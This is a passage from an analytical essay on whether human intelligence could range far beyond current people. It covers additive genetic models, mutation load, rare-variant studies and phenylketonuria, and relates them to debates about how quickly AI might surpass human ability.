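With 10,000 places, the average person has 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000, and one SD is about 71 copies. The best genotype, with all 20,000 favourable copies, is √20,000, or about 141, SDs above the average.

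Nobody comes near the best possible genotype because the good and bad draws nearly cancel out. Getting all 20,000 favourable copies is as unlikely as tossing 20,000 heads in a row, about 1 in 10⁶⁰²⁰. The top person in tickybob's population of 10 billion, at 6.5 SDs above average, would have only about 460 more favourable copies than average, which is 52.3 per cent of the 20,000, while the unluckiest would have 47.7 per cent. Everyone alive would fit into 13 of the 283 SDs between the worst genotype and the best.

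The 141 SDs are SDs of the genetic part of intelligence. To convert them to SDs of IQ, which also reflects upbringing and luck, multiply by the square root of heritability. Frequency matters as well. If the favourable version has a frequency of *p* instead of 0.5, the average person already has most of the good copies when *p* is high, and the distance in SDs of IQ becomes

√(2*N* × heritability × (1 − *p*) / *p*).

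| Variable places | Frequency of the favourable version | Heritability | Best genotype, in SDs of IQ above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 100% | 141 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 50% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 50% | 33 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 20% | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 20% | 6.7 |

Unequal effects shorten the distance further, from 141 SDs to 113 if the effects follow a bell curve centred on zero. The best genotype falls to the level of the most able living person only in the last row of the table, which assumes few places and low heritability. A total of 1,000 places looks too low, since researchers have already found 620 variants for intelligence and have found more with each larger sample.

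### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

In the best-known claim of this kind, Hsu assumes about 10,000 variants and, for simplicity, ignores how common each one is. One SD then corresponds to roughly √10,000 = 100 extra favourable variants, so someone with nearly all the favourable variants would be about 100 SDs above average. He puts the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleagues thought him quicker than Einstein, at perhaps 6 SDs, or 600 extra variants.

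Hsu's own data support a smaller number. He thinks most of the variants are uncommon and slightly harmful, and in a toy model he gives each harmful version a frequency of 10 per cent. The average person then carries 1,000 of them, and someone 3 SDs above average carries 900. One SD is therefore a difference of about 33, and a person with none would be only 30 SDs above average.

The figure of 10,000 is uncertain. Hsu compared the DNA of several thousand people and estimated that a difference of one SD in ability corresponds to about 40 variants, but the noise in that comparison was larger, at 50 to 100 variants. He treats 10,000 as a rough upper limit.

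The same idea came up in a comment on a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted that superintelligence was plausible. A reader named Carl replied that nobody has all the variants that raise intelligence, and that a person who did would be well beyond the smartest people ever observed (Econlib, 2013). Carl's argument depends only on the effects of favourable variants continuing to add up a little beyond the present range, not on a specific number of SDs.

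If Carl and Hsu are right, living people cover only a small part of the range of intelligence that a single brain design allows. This would support Yudkowsky's view that intelligence can extend far beyond Einstein's, and changes no bigger than "engine tweaks" could reach those levels. But it would also weaken the inference from a shared design to a small performance range, because brains with the same design could differ enormously.

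On Slate Star Codex, Alexander extends Hsu's argument. He suggests that if evolution changed the ancestors of chimps on the scale Hsu describes, the gap between living people could be as wide as the gap between a mouse and an average person. That doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Having room for a hundred standard deviations above the average person doesn't make any one of them a large difference in intelligence, and nobody knows how many standard deviations separate a mouse from a human.

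We also learn little about development effort from this result, because someone would still have to find which of the 20,000 copies to change. In 2014, Hsu expected that a million people would be enough to find most of the variants for cognitive ability, and that scientists could predict cognitive ability from DNA within ten years. Twelve years later, the largest study has half a million people, and the best scores explain about a tenth of the variance.

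### Whether the effects keep adding up

Height shows what can go wrong with the extrapolation. Hsu estimates that about 10,000 variants also affect height, so by the same reasoning the tallest possible man would be 100 SDs above average. At 7 cm per SD, he would be 175 + 700 = 875 cm tall, five times the average. He would weigh about 5³ = 125 times as much, but his leg bones would have only 5² = 25 times the cross-section, so each square centimetre of bone would carry five times the normal load. Even if each variant adds a millimetre in ordinary people, the effects could not add up to a man 875 cm tall.

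Hsu gives two reasons to expect the effects of genetic variants to add up. First, sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes that work only together, as Tooby and Cosmides argued, so selection acts mainly on variants that help by themselves. Second, two uncommon variants rarely occur together. If each has a frequency of 10 per cent, only about one gamete in a hundred carries both, so any interaction between them contributes little to the differences between people.

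The data support him within the range they cover. Okbay and colleagues searched for variants whose second copy has a different effect from the first and found none, and the twin study found a straight-line relationship between scores and ability from the lowest scores to the highest. But the people studied all fall in a narrow band around the average, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. The rarity of interactions in ordinary people is also no evidence about a genome that combines thousands of unusual variants, though this limitation is less worrying if the best genotype consists mostly of variants that are already common.

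Farm breeding is better evidence, because it has moved populations outside their old range. Breeders have selected maize for high and low oil content for more than a hundred generations, and Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow's figure of 32 standard deviations of the original population between the two strains. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay nearly one a day. The maize figure is the gap between strains bred in opposite directions, so the high strain has moved less than 32 standard deviations from the start, and new mutations may have helped. The oil content of a seed is also simpler to increase than the ability to reason.

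These doubts apply much less to a smaller claim. Hsu thinks some possible genotypes are as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond a normal person, which would put them about 12 SDs above average. In the coin-toss model, such a genotype has about 850 more favourable copies than average, or 54 per cent of the total instead of 50. The straight line would have to extend to only about twice the distance that people already cover.

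### Side effects and social causes

Variants that raise intelligence may do harm elsewhere, for example by making the brain use more energy. This could explain why selection has not spread them to everyone. But variants can also persist without such a tradeoff, because selection can hardly act on such small effects. If 10,000 places in the genome contribute equally to IQ, each has two equally common variants, and heritability is 50 per cent, then one copy of the variant that raises IQ adds only 0.15 points. Mutation also keeps supplying new variants that are slightly harmful and have no hidden benefit.

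Okbay and colleagues found that people with higher polygenic scores for education had a lower risk of all ten common diseases they examined. This counts against the variants causing large harms to health, but it doesn't prove that they improve health, because education and money may have protected these people. It also can't rule out harms that appear only when someone has thousands more copies of favourable variants than anyone has now.

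Family influence on the associations is a more serious problem for choosing variants than for the calculation. A variant that predicts schooling only because it is common in well-off families would do nothing for the person who received it. The √(2*N*) formula doesn't use measured effects, so such errors affect the result only if they inflate the number of variants or the heritability, and the lower rows of the table allow for both.

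### An IQ with nobody to compare it to

Someone 100 SDs above the mean would have an IQ of 100 + 100 × 15 = 1,600. Alexander's "IQ 1000 or so" is a loose conversion, and he says it sounds absurd, like a food supplement that makes people light years tall. IQ only ranks people, and above about 200 there is nobody left to outrank, so no test could distinguish an IQ of 600 from one of 1,600.

Another Econlib reader, Cryptomys, asked what an IQ of 500 or a chess rating of 10,000 would even mean. The chess question has an answer because a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three quarters of the available points in their games. The greatest human players reached ratings of about 2,800, and chess programs had already passed 3,000 when Cryptomys wrote. Ratings can keep rising because programs can play each other. For IQ, the calculation yields only a number of favourable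 variants, and someone would still have to find out what a person with that many could do.

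## Mutation load and the view that most brains are slightly damaged copies of a better one

Hsu supposes that most of the variants behind differences in intelligence are uncommon and slightly harmful. If so, a person with all the favourable versions would have an ordinary human brain without the faults everyone else carries, rather than a new kind of brain. Geneticists call a person's burden of harmful variants their mutation load. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Spell-checking the genome to remove burden of bad genetic mutations* (2014) quotes the physicist-turned-geneticist Gregory Cochran, who thinks this load must matter a great deal for intelligence because intelligence is probably the most complex human adaptation. If he is right, correcting the errors could make people far more intelligent without anyone having to invent anything.

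### A slow car with a broken fuel tank

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, uses this idea against the claim that AI will cross the human range quickly because human brains are alike. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. The owner is also building a car from scratch, which is still slower than the slowest rocket car. Because the rocket cars are so similar, the owner expects the homemade car to be going very fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour.

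The owner is wrong because the slow rocket cars may just have broken fuel tanks. A mechanic could repair one in an afternoon, since whoever designed the fast cars has already done nearly all the work. The homemade car still needs that work, which Grace puts at two centuries.

She distinguishes a better design from a better instance of the same design. Einstein's brain may have been a better instance, with fewer faults than the village idiot's. In that case the two brains have almost the same design, but that doesn't show that engineers could improve a machine from the village idiot's level to Einstein's with little effort. Repairing the faults in the village idiot's brain would produce Einstein's only because the rest of the brain already matches his. A machine that performs as badly as the village idiot may do so because nobody yet knows how to build a better one.

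Grace also gives the extreme case of a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. Machines became as capable as dead people long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that they were about to overtake the living. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks what matters most, electrical activity. Grace agreed, and answered that brains can be alike in structure and still differ in important ways. The example therefore weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than it first seems to, because someone could still hold that brains alike in both structure and activity perform alike.

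The broken fuel tank is a better example, because it also bears on the range of performance. A single leak can slow a car from hundreds of miles an hour to walking pace, so two cars that differ in one small part can differ in speed by almost any amount. AI Impacts therefore says that the similarity of brains reveals little about the "true" range of human performance. The range could still be narrow, because some faults, such as a broken radio, don't affect a car's speed, and nobody can tell from the number of faults alone how many affect performance.

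### How mutation and selection reach a balance

Population genetics gives a reason to expect the faults that Grace's argument relies on. In *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics*, Maxwell retells an explanation that the geneticist Hermann Muller gave in 1950. If a delivery company buys two trucks a year and each lasts three years, the fleet settles at 2 × 3 = 6 trucks. Harmful mutations likewise enter the population at a steady rate and stay until selection removes them, which takes longer when the harm is mild.

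For a single gene, the usual approximation is

*q* ≈ *μ* / (*hs*).

- *q* is the share of all copies of the gene in the population that are harmful.
- *μ* is the probability that a working copy mutates into a harmful one in a generation.
- *s* is the strength of selection, the fraction by which having two harmful copies reduces a person's expected number of surviving children.
- *h* is the share of that reduction that a person with only one harmful copy suffers. It is 0 if one copy does no harm and 1 if one copy does as much harm as two.

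The formula comes from setting gains equal to losses. As long as most copies of the gene work, mutation raises *q* by about *μ* in each generation. Nearly all the harmful copies are in people who have only one, and those people have fewer surviving children by a fraction *hs*, so selection lowers *q* by about *q* × *hs*. The two cancel when *μ* = *q* × *hs*. (If *h* is very close to 0, selection acts mainly on people with two harmful copies, and the approximation fails.)

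If one working copy in 100,000 mutates in each generation and a single harmful copy reduces a person's number of children by 1 per cent on average, then *q* = 0.00001 / 0.01 = 0.001. Since everyone has two copies of the gene, about one person in 500 carries a harmful one. With a 10 per cent reduction, only about one person in 5,000 does. Mild faults therefore become more common than severe ones. With 10,000 genes whose harmful copies have the 1 per cent effect, the average person would carry 20 harmful copies.

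No term on the right-hand side of the formula measures how hard it is to improve a brain. Grace concludes that people would differ in intelligence whether the design was easy or almost impossible to improve, so the differences are poor evidence about development effort. She allows for an exception if the harm done by a typical mutation is closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human. She also accepts that the differences would be stronger evidence if harmful mutations seemed unlikely to cause much variation by themselves, but she sees no reason to think so without further study.

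### A person with no harmful variants

The same reasoning gives an estimate of how good an undamaged brain might be. Suppose that people carry *M* harmful variants on average, that they inherit each one independently, and that each lowers intelligence by the same amount. The number each person carries then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens given many chances. Its variance equals its mean, so the SD is √*M*. Someone with none has *M* fewer than average, which is *M* / √*M* = √*M* SDs.

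| Average number of harmful variants | Person with none, in SDs above average | Chance of having none | IQ points lost per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1 in 22,000 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 10⁴³ | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1 in 10⁴³⁴ | 0.5 |

The last column is based on the assumption that harmful variants cause all the differences in IQ. On that assumption, the average number of harmful variants per person can't be as low as 10, because a person with none would have an IQ of 147 and nobody could score higher. If the average is 1,000, nobody has ever come close to an undamaged brain, since even someone with an IQ of 160 would carry about 870 harmful variants.

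If load explains only part of the variance in IQ, the distance is multiplied by the square root of that fraction. With an average of 1,000 variants, an undamaged person would be 10 SDs above average if load explained a tenth of the variance, and 3.2 SDs above if it explained a hundredth.

Maxwell reports that Muller thought people carry about eight harmful mutations, while recent estimates are 12,000 to 13,000, with a smaller average effect. Neither number can be used directly in the formula, because geneticists count a variant as harmful if it reduces the number of surviving children, whether or not it affects the brain. A variant's effect on survival also depends on the environment. Maxwell gives the example of type 1 diabetes, which was once a fatal childhood disease, but people who have it can now live to have children.

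### Mitchell's hypothesis and Crabtree's decline

In 2012 Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, suggested on his blog looking for mutations that lower intelligence from that of an ideal, undamaged human, instead of searching for the genes behind high intelligence. Smithsonian magazine's *Is There a Gene That Makes People Stupid?* quotes his reasoning that mutations which raised intelligence during human evolution will have spread to everybody, so they can't explain why people differ today. New mutations are much more likely to break something than to improve it. Mitchell expected the mutations that lower intelligence to differ from person to person.

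Some of his evidence has not held up in larger studies. He pointed out that searches for common variants had found nothing, but larger searches have since found hundreds. He also cited a study of 74 people with alcohol dependence, in which those with a greater number of rare missing or duplicated stretches of chromosome had lower test scores. Marioni, Penke and colleagues (2014) note in *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* that three much larger studies failed to reproduce this result.

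The geneticist Gerald Crabtree went further and argued that the load is growing, so human intellect is slowly declining. He estimated that intelligence depends on 2,000 to 5,000 genes. Popular Science's *Are People Getting Dumber?* quotes him describing these genes as "links in a chain", any one of which causes intellectual disability if it fails. Mitchell replied to him in *Genetic entropy and the human intellect* (2013), and argues in the magazine that biological systems can cope with the failure of several parts and that selection keeps the load from accumulating.

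Kalinka, Kelava and Lewitus add in *Our robust intellect* that steady decline mainly threatens species that reproduce without sex. In such a species, once the least damaged line picks up a new fault, all its descendants inherit it. Sexual reproduction can combine the sound genes of two parents in a child who has fewer faults than either. They also think Crabtree counted too many genes, because he extrapolated from the X chromosome, which has unusually many genes active in the brain.

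Kalinka and colleagues still don't rule out that the brain carries a heavy load of harmful mutations. If two mutations together do less harm than the sum of their separate effects, selection removes them less efficiently. The rapid growth of the human brain may also have left harmful variants. When a beneficial variant spreads quickly, a slightly harmful one beside it on the chromosome can spread with it, and selection takes a long time to make the harmful one rare. Kalinka and colleagues expect such variants to be declining now. This counts against Crabtree but not against Grace, whose argument requires only that people carry faults, even if they carry no more than their grandparents did.

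### Counting faults in real genomes

If mutation load explains much of the variation in intelligence, people with fewer harmful variants should score higher. Marioni and colleagues tested this in two groups of Scots who took the same intelligence test at age 11 and again in old age. The group born in 1921 was retested at about 79, and the group born in 1936 at about 70. The researchers counted the rare variants in each person's genes, mostly ones that alter a protein. They defined a variant as rare if at most 1 per cent of chromosomes carried it.

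People in the older group had an average of 186 such variants, with an SD of 16.7. That is slightly larger than the SD of √186 = 13.6 under the simple model's Poisson distribution, so someone with none would be 186 / 16.7 = 11 SDs below the average count instead of 13.6. But the number of variants didn't predict test scores in childhood or old age. Among the 940 people born in 1936 who had childhood scores, the margin of error allows a loss of at most about one IQ point for each extra SD of variants, so the count explains less than half a per cent of the variance.

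This is strong evidence against a crude version of the theory, in which every rare change to a protein does a little harm. It is weaker evidence against a version in which only some of the 186 matter, because the harmless ones would hide the effect of the harmful ones. The test also covered only variants already seen in a sample of about 12,000 people, so it missed most of the rarest ones, which are the most likely to be harmful.

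In *Ultra-rare disruptive and damaging mutations influence educational attainment in the general population*, Ganna, Genovese and colleagues (2016) looked for those. They considered only genes in which harmful variants are unusually scarce, a sign that selection removes them quickly. The commentary *What can rare variant genetics tell us about cognition and intellectual difficulties?* describes their sample as 14,133 people from Sweden, Estonia and Finland, of whom 5,047 had schizophrenia.

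A quarter of the people had at least one disruptive variant, which stops a gene from making a complete protein, and about as many had a damaging variant, which alters the protein in a way that probably impairs it. Each disruptive variant was associated with 3.1 fewer months of education (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 4.3) and 14 per cent lower odds of going to college, and each damaging variant with 2.9 fewer months of education. The association with years of education was more than twice as strong for genes especially active in the brain, and it remained when the researchers analysed the people with schizophrenia separately.

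These faults clearly matter, but most people have few of them. If repairing a disruptive variant added 3.1 months of education and repairing a damaging one added 2.9, repairing all of them in everyone would raise average education by only about a month and a half.

### Eight genes in UK Biobank

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, analysed the protein-coding DNA of a much larger sample, 454,787 UK Biobank volunteers. They looked for genes in which a truncating variant, one that cuts the protein short, was associated with less education, slower reactions or a lower score on the short reasoning test. They found eight such genes, four of which were associated with the reasoning score strongly enough to pass the threshold for that test.

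| Gene | Carriers who took the reasoning test | Average difference, in SDs | Equivalent in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDM5B | 79 | −0.55 | −8 |
| ANKRD12 | 53 | −0.69 | −10 |
| CACNA1A | 29 | −0.82 | −12 |
| RC3H2 | 16 | −1.13 | −17 |

The largest estimated effects are based on the fewest people and are probably too large. A gene with only 16 carriers passes such a strict threshold only if they happen to score very low.

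KDM5B is the best-studied of the eight. About one volunteer in 1,900 has a truncated copy, and these people spent an average of 1.5 fewer years in education, more than fifty times the median effect of a common variant. People with two faulty copies have an intellectual disability. In memory tests, mice with one faulty copy did worse than normal mice but better than mice with two. This is hard to reconcile with Crabtree's chain, in which a broken link causes disability, because one faulty copy of KDM5B usually leaves a person within the ordinary range, with a slightly worse version of the common design.

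Kingdom, Beaumont and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic modifiers of rare variants in monogenic developmental disorder loci*, studied 599 genes in which a single faulty copy can cause a developmental disorder. Volunteers with two to five damaging variants in these genes did worse on many cognitive and social measures, and the variants' effects added up, as the √*M* calculation assumes. A high polygenic score for education partly offset these effects, and carriers with a diagnosed disorder had much lower scores than carriers without one.

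There is also some sign of the selection that the theory requires. According to *Rare genetic variants in genes and loci*, volunteers with damaging variants in the same set of genes had fewer children than other people, although the difference was statistically clear only in men. The study can't show whether this was because of their lower cognitive scores or their poorer mental health.

### How much of the ordinary range rare variants explain

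A variant can have a large effect on its carriers and still explain almost none of the variance. If one person in 1,900 scores 0.55 SDs lower on reasoning because of KDM5B, the gene accounts for about 0.55² / 1,900 = 0.016 per cent of the variance in reasoning scores.

Including more genes makes little difference. Chen and colleagues found that having a truncating variant in any of the genes that tolerate them badly explained 0.15 per cent of the variance in education. Milder damaging variants explained another 0.05 per cent. A polygenic score of common variants explained 1.3 per cent, but it was much weaker than the best scores available because the researchers had built it without UK Biobank data. Other geneticists estimate that all rare variants in protein-coding DNA together explain about 1 per cent of the variance in adult cognitive performance.

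*Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the association for *g* itself. Among 76,783 volunteers without schizophrenia, those with truncating or harmful protein-altering variants in sensitive genes had lower *g*. The influence may be stronger in small children than in the adults in UK Biobank. The Wellcome Sanger Institute reports that in British children the link between rare variants and cognitive ability was strongest at age four and weakened as they grew up.

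Protein-coding DNA is only a small part of the genome, so these studies don't rule out a heavier load in the rest of it. If rare variants matter as much for intelligence as they did on average for the 34 traits in the whole-genome study, they might explain a tenth of the variance in IQ, and common variants would still explain most of the genetic variance.

Common variants might also be faults that do too little harm for selection to remove, but they could equally be alternatives that are better in some circumstances and worse in others. The association studies show only which version goes with higher scores, which isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. Serious damage in protein-coding genes is well established, but most people don't have it. The mild damage that would make nearly every brain a flawed copy is still mostly a hypothesis.

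### Why the faults show up among low scorers

In a 2015 forum discussion of Cochran's idea, one participant objected that mutation load seems to matter only at the bottom of the range. Rare mutations can push someone far below average, but if they also explained differences among everyone else, studies of exceptionally able people should show it. The participant cited work by Spain and colleagues on people selected as children for test scores in roughly the top 3 in 10,000, which hadn't found rare variants that raise intelligence.

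Another participant replied that this was the wrong thing to look for, since under the theory able people have fewer harmful variants, not rare helpful ones. In a simplified version of the reply's calculation, suppose there are 10,000 harmful variants, each carried by one person in 100 and each lowering IQ by 1.5 points. The average person carries 100 of them, with an SD of 10, and someone 3.3 SDs above average in IQ carries about 67. A variant that appears 30 times in an ordinary group should then appear about 20 times in an equally large group of very able people. But Spain's team tested some 200,000 variants, and chance alone would produce thousands of gaps that size. The study could therefore have missed all 10,000 harmful variants even if together they explained all the differences in intelligence.

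The reply reconciles the theory with that study but doesn't provide evidence for the theory. The objection is also partly right, because in the research on British children the rare variants had larger effects among low scorers than among high scorers. A load of a few serious faults would produce this kind of asymmetry even if every fault did equal harm, because people can have many more faults than average but can't have fewer than zero. With an average of 10 faults, about one person in 290 would have 20 or more, but only one in 22,000 would have none.

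### What damage leaves unexplained

Alexander often uses mutation load as an explanation, but on Slate Star Codex he worries that it leaves too much unexplained here. It may well explain the gap between Einstein and the average person, but the gap between a mouse and the average person still seems immeasurably larger to him. That is hard to reconcile with the decades that chess and Go programs took to cross the human range.

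He is right that the theory doesn't specify how wide the range is, since the √*M* calculation gives its width only in SDs. He tries to fill this gap with an imaginary "Zoological IQ". A fault can make a rocket car 200 miles an hour slower, but it can't do that to a bicycle. Similarly, if the undamaged human brain is far beyond any animal's, faults could lower a person's ability a lot and still leave them well above a chimp. This makes mutation load compatible with a wide human range, but only by assuming the enormous gap between humans and chimps that would make such a range possible.

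Alexander adds that most harmful mutations probably make a brain less efficient for its weight rather than smaller. Differences in brain volume would then understate differences in ability. The weak correlation between brain volume and IQ fits this view, but it also fits any other cause of differences in ability that doesn't change brain volume, including education.

Grace's distinction also raises a problem with the line that Yudkowsky drew, which compares a typical chimp with the village idiot. If the village idiot is a badly damaged instance of the human design, his position shows how far damage can lower a person, and his distance from the chimp is a poor guide to how much evolution improved the design. In a reply to a reader, Grace suggested that the distance from the best chimp to the best human would mostly reflect improvements in design, because neither would be held back by many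 faults.

The same reader who objected to the dead brain asked whether computers might also quickly become better copies of a design. Grace answered that a broken object is easy to improve because someone already has the good design. The most advanced AI is by definition the best that anyone has managed to design, and she thought it would be strange for a project with so much effort behind it to have a good design but only broken copies of it.

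It may be less strange than she suggests. The owner of the slow rocket car knows something is wrong because faster ones are standing next to it. The builders of the first machine of its kind have no working copy to compare it with, so they could miss a fault for years, and whoever finally repaired it would see a sudden jump in ability. The reader also thought that one design may allow a wider range of intelligence than humans show. Human brains would be an example if people carry a thousand mild faults each, because nobody would ever have seen the design working as it should.

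## Phenylketonuria, where one faulty enzyme causes severe impairment that diet prevents

Doctors can't yet repair most of the harmful mutations a person carries, but they have long been able to prevent most of the harm from one of the worst. Phenylketonuria (PKU) is an inherited disorder in which the body can't properly break down phenylalanine, an amino acid present in nearly all dietary protein. Without treatment, it usually causes severe intellectual disability. Babies with PKU who start a special diet soon after birth grow up with IQs close to average.

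### From a liver enzyme to the brain

The PAH gene encodes phenylalanine hydroxylase, an enzyme that turns the amino acid phenylalanine into another, tyrosine. People with PKU have two faulty copies of the gene, one from each parent. The enzyme works almost entirely in the liver, according to the 2026 review *Phenylketonuria in Saudi Arabia*, so the original fault isn't in the brain.

Without the enzyme, phenylalanine accumulates in the blood. Its concentration is normally below 120 micromoles per litre (µmol/L) but exceeds 1,200 in untreated people with the severe, "classic" form. Some of the surplus turns into phenylketones, which leave the body in urine and give the disorder its name. The body also runs short of tyrosine, which it needs to make dopamine, adrenaline and the pigment in skin and hair.

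Most of the damage is in the brain, probably because of how amino acids get there. A protein called LAT1 carries phenylalanine and several other large amino acids across the blood–brain barrier, the layer of cells that separates the brain from the bloodstream. *Large Neutral Amino Acid Supplementation Exerts Its Effect through Three Synergistic Mechanisms* reports that LAT1 is more than 95 per cent saturated and binds phenylalanine strongly. When there is excess phenylalanine in the blood, LAT1 therefore carries more of it and less of the other amino acids, leaving the brain with too much phenylalanine and too little of the rest.

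The shortage probably slows protein production in the brain. It also lowers the supply of dopamine and serotonin, neurotransmitters that carry signals between neurons and are made from tyrosine and tryptophan. Phenylalanine lowers the supply further by inhibiting the enzymes that start the production of both, according to *Clinical, genetic, and experimental research of hyperphenylalaninemia*.

Phenylalanine may also interfere with myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates nerve fibres. *Genetic etiology and clinical challenges of phenylketonuria* describes evidence that phenylalanine blocks an enzyme needed to make cholesterol, and that it may switch myelin-producing cells into a form that doesn't make myelin. But myelin-producing cells taken from rats with high phenylalanine can still make normal myelin in a dish, and nobody knows exactly how the damage happens.

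### IQ with and without the diet

In the 1930s Asbjørn Følling, a Norwegian doctor, traced the disability to excess phenylalanine. In the 1950s Horst Bickel showed that a diet low in phenylalanine could prevent it, and in the 1960s Robert Guthrie developed a test cheap and simple enough to screen every newborn. People on the diet eat very little natural protein and get their other amino acids from a protein substitute.

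In untreated children, IQ typically falls to 40 or lower by age one, according to *Can untreated PKU patients escape from intellectual disability?* (van Vliet, van Wegberg and colleagues, 2018). The fullest collection of results for treated people is *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients* (O'Sullivan, Tomazos and colleagues, 2025). It covers 28 studies of people who started treatment early, usually within three months of birth. The ranges below run from the lowest study average to the highest.

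| Group | Average IQ | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Children treated early | 94.0 to 104.0 | 11 |
| Children still on the diet | 97.3 to 106.5 | 3 |
| Children who had left the diet | 87.9 to 95.6 | 3 |
| Adults who had stayed on the diet | 112 | 1 |
| Adults who had left the diet early | 81 | 1 |

The 31-point difference between the two groups of adults is a poor estimate of the effect of leaving the diet, because the figures come from different small studies. Comparisons with unaffected siblings better show how much damage remains after early treatment, since siblings share parents and a home. Siblings scored on average 5 points higher than the children with PKU and 2 points higher than the adults with PKU. Gaps with other comparison groups varied by study and test, reaching 19 points. Several of the review's authors work for PTC Therapeutics, which sells a drug for PKU and so has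 an interest in the diet's shortcomings.

O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a finding that each four-week delay in starting treatment lowers IQ by about 4 points. At that rate, a year without treatment would lower IQ by about 52 points, which is not far from the drop in untreated babies.

### Leaving the diet in childhood

Families who give up the diet may differ from families who keep to it in ways that also affect test scores, such as how much time and money the parents have. Researchers in the United States tried to deal with this problem in a collaborative study. According to *Phenylketonuria in adulthood* (2002), the study ran from 1967 to 1983 and enrolled 211 newborns with PKU, who were kept on the diet until they were six. The researchers then randomly assigned each child to continue or stop the diet, and followed 125 of them to the age of ten. When some participants returned for tests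 as adults, those who had stopped the diet had lower scores and more medical and behavioural problems.

In *Intellectual Development in 12-Year-Old Children Treated for Phenylketonuria*, Azen, Koch and colleagues (1991) give more detail on 95 of the children. Twenty-three had kept their phenylalanine below 900 µmol/L beyond the age of ten, and the other 72 had lost control of it between the ages of 18 months and ten years. Children who lost control later scored higher at 12. The 23 showed no deficits except in arithmetic, and nine in ten of all the children had slipped in that subject since the age of six.

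This comparison is weaker than the random assignment suggests. If a child's phenylalanine rose permanently at 18 months, that happened long before anyone was told to stop the diet, so the age at which control failed partly depended on the family. The parents' IQs also predicted the children's scores. But the biochemistry gives an independent reason to think that phenylalanine itself did some of the harm.

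### How many points for how much phenylalanine

Waisbren, Noel and colleagues (2007), in *Phenylalanine blood levels and clinical outcomes in phenylketonuria*, combined correlations from 40 studies. In people treated early, phenylalanine levels from birth to age 12 correlated with IQ at −0.35, or 12 per cent of the variance. Each extra 100 µmol/L predicted an IQ 1.3 to 3.1 points lower. Each extra 100 µmol/L in the lifetime average predicted an IQ 1.9 to 4.1 points lower, so someone who averaged 600 µmol/L should score about 4 to 8 points below someone who averaged 400.

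*The complete European guidelines on phenylketonuria* point out that the lifetime slope comes from patients with levels between 394 and 666 µmol/L. If the same slope of 1.9 to 4.1 points per 100 µmol/L held from a normal level of 120 up to 1,200, the loss would be 21 to 44 points. An average person would then have an IQ of 56 to 79, well above the 40 or lower of untreated children. Many untreated people have levels above 1,200, which may explain part of the difference. High levels in the first months of life may also do more harm than the same levels later.

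A steady phenylalanine level seems to be better than a fluctuating one. In *Adult cognitive outcomes in phenylketonuria*, a study of 56 adults treated early, fluctuations during childhood and the average level in adulthood together predicted about 40 per cent of the variation in cognitive scores. That is several times what brain volume predicts in the general population, although so small a sample could easily overestimate the figure.

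### People who escape the damage

A few people with PKU reach adulthood without treatment and still have normal intelligence. Van Vliet and colleagues found 59 published cases with an IQ of at least 80, despite a phenylalanine level of at least 1,200 µmol/L and no treatment before the age of seven. Two of them had IQs of 120 or more. *Untreated PKU Patients without Intellectual Disability* adds 16 cases.

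Doctors once thought that 1 or 2 per cent of people with PKU escape disability, but screening of pregnant women suggests a figure closer to 10 per cent. Of the 59 reported cases, 45 were women, 12 were men, and two were people whose sex wasn't given. Many of the women learned they had PKU only after having an affected child, so similar men have probably gone unnoticed.

Something must protect these people. Brain scans of two of them showed very little phenylalanine despite high levels in the blood, so their blood–brain barriers may keep it out. Another had a high level in the fluid around the brain, which suggests brains can also differ in how well they tolerate it. The protection is often incomplete, since at least 19 of the 59 had other neurological, psychological or behavioural symptoms.

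Phenylalanine can also harm people who don't have the PKU genotype. Waisbren, Hanley and colleagues, in *Outcome at age 4 years in offspring of women with maternal phenylketonuria*, note that untreated PKU in a pregnant woman puts her child at greater risk of developmental problems. The child usually inherits a working copy of PAH from the father, but is exposed in the womb to far too much phenylalanine from the mother's blood.

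### Drugs that lower phenylalanine

New drugs let people lower phenylalanine without relying only on diet. Sepiapterin, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in July 2025, turns into a helper molecule that phenylalanine hydroxylase needs. *Small-Molecule Drugs Approved by the FDA in 2025* adds that it helps misfolded copies of the enzyme take their proper shape. *Effects of oral sepiapterin on blood Phe concentration* reports a trial in which 73 per cent of 156 people responded to the drug. In the trial's second part, with 98 people, phenylalanine fell by 63 per cent after six weeks on sepiapterin and rose by 1 per cent on placebo.

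Pegvaliase is an injected enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine in place of the faulty one. BioMarin (2026), its manufacturer, announced in February that the FDA had extended the drug's approval to patients as young as 12. In the company's trial, the average phenylalanine level fell over 72 weeks from 1,025 to 567 µmol/L in adolescents on the drug, and from 1,029 to 973 µmol/L in those on diet alone.

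These trials measured blood phenylalanine and did not test intelligence. By Waisbren's lifetime slope, the extra reduction of about 409 µmol/L from pegvaliase would correspond to 8 to 17 IQ points. But that slope compares people whose levels differed throughout life, so it doesn't predict the effect of lowering someone's level at 15, when much of the damage may already be permanent.

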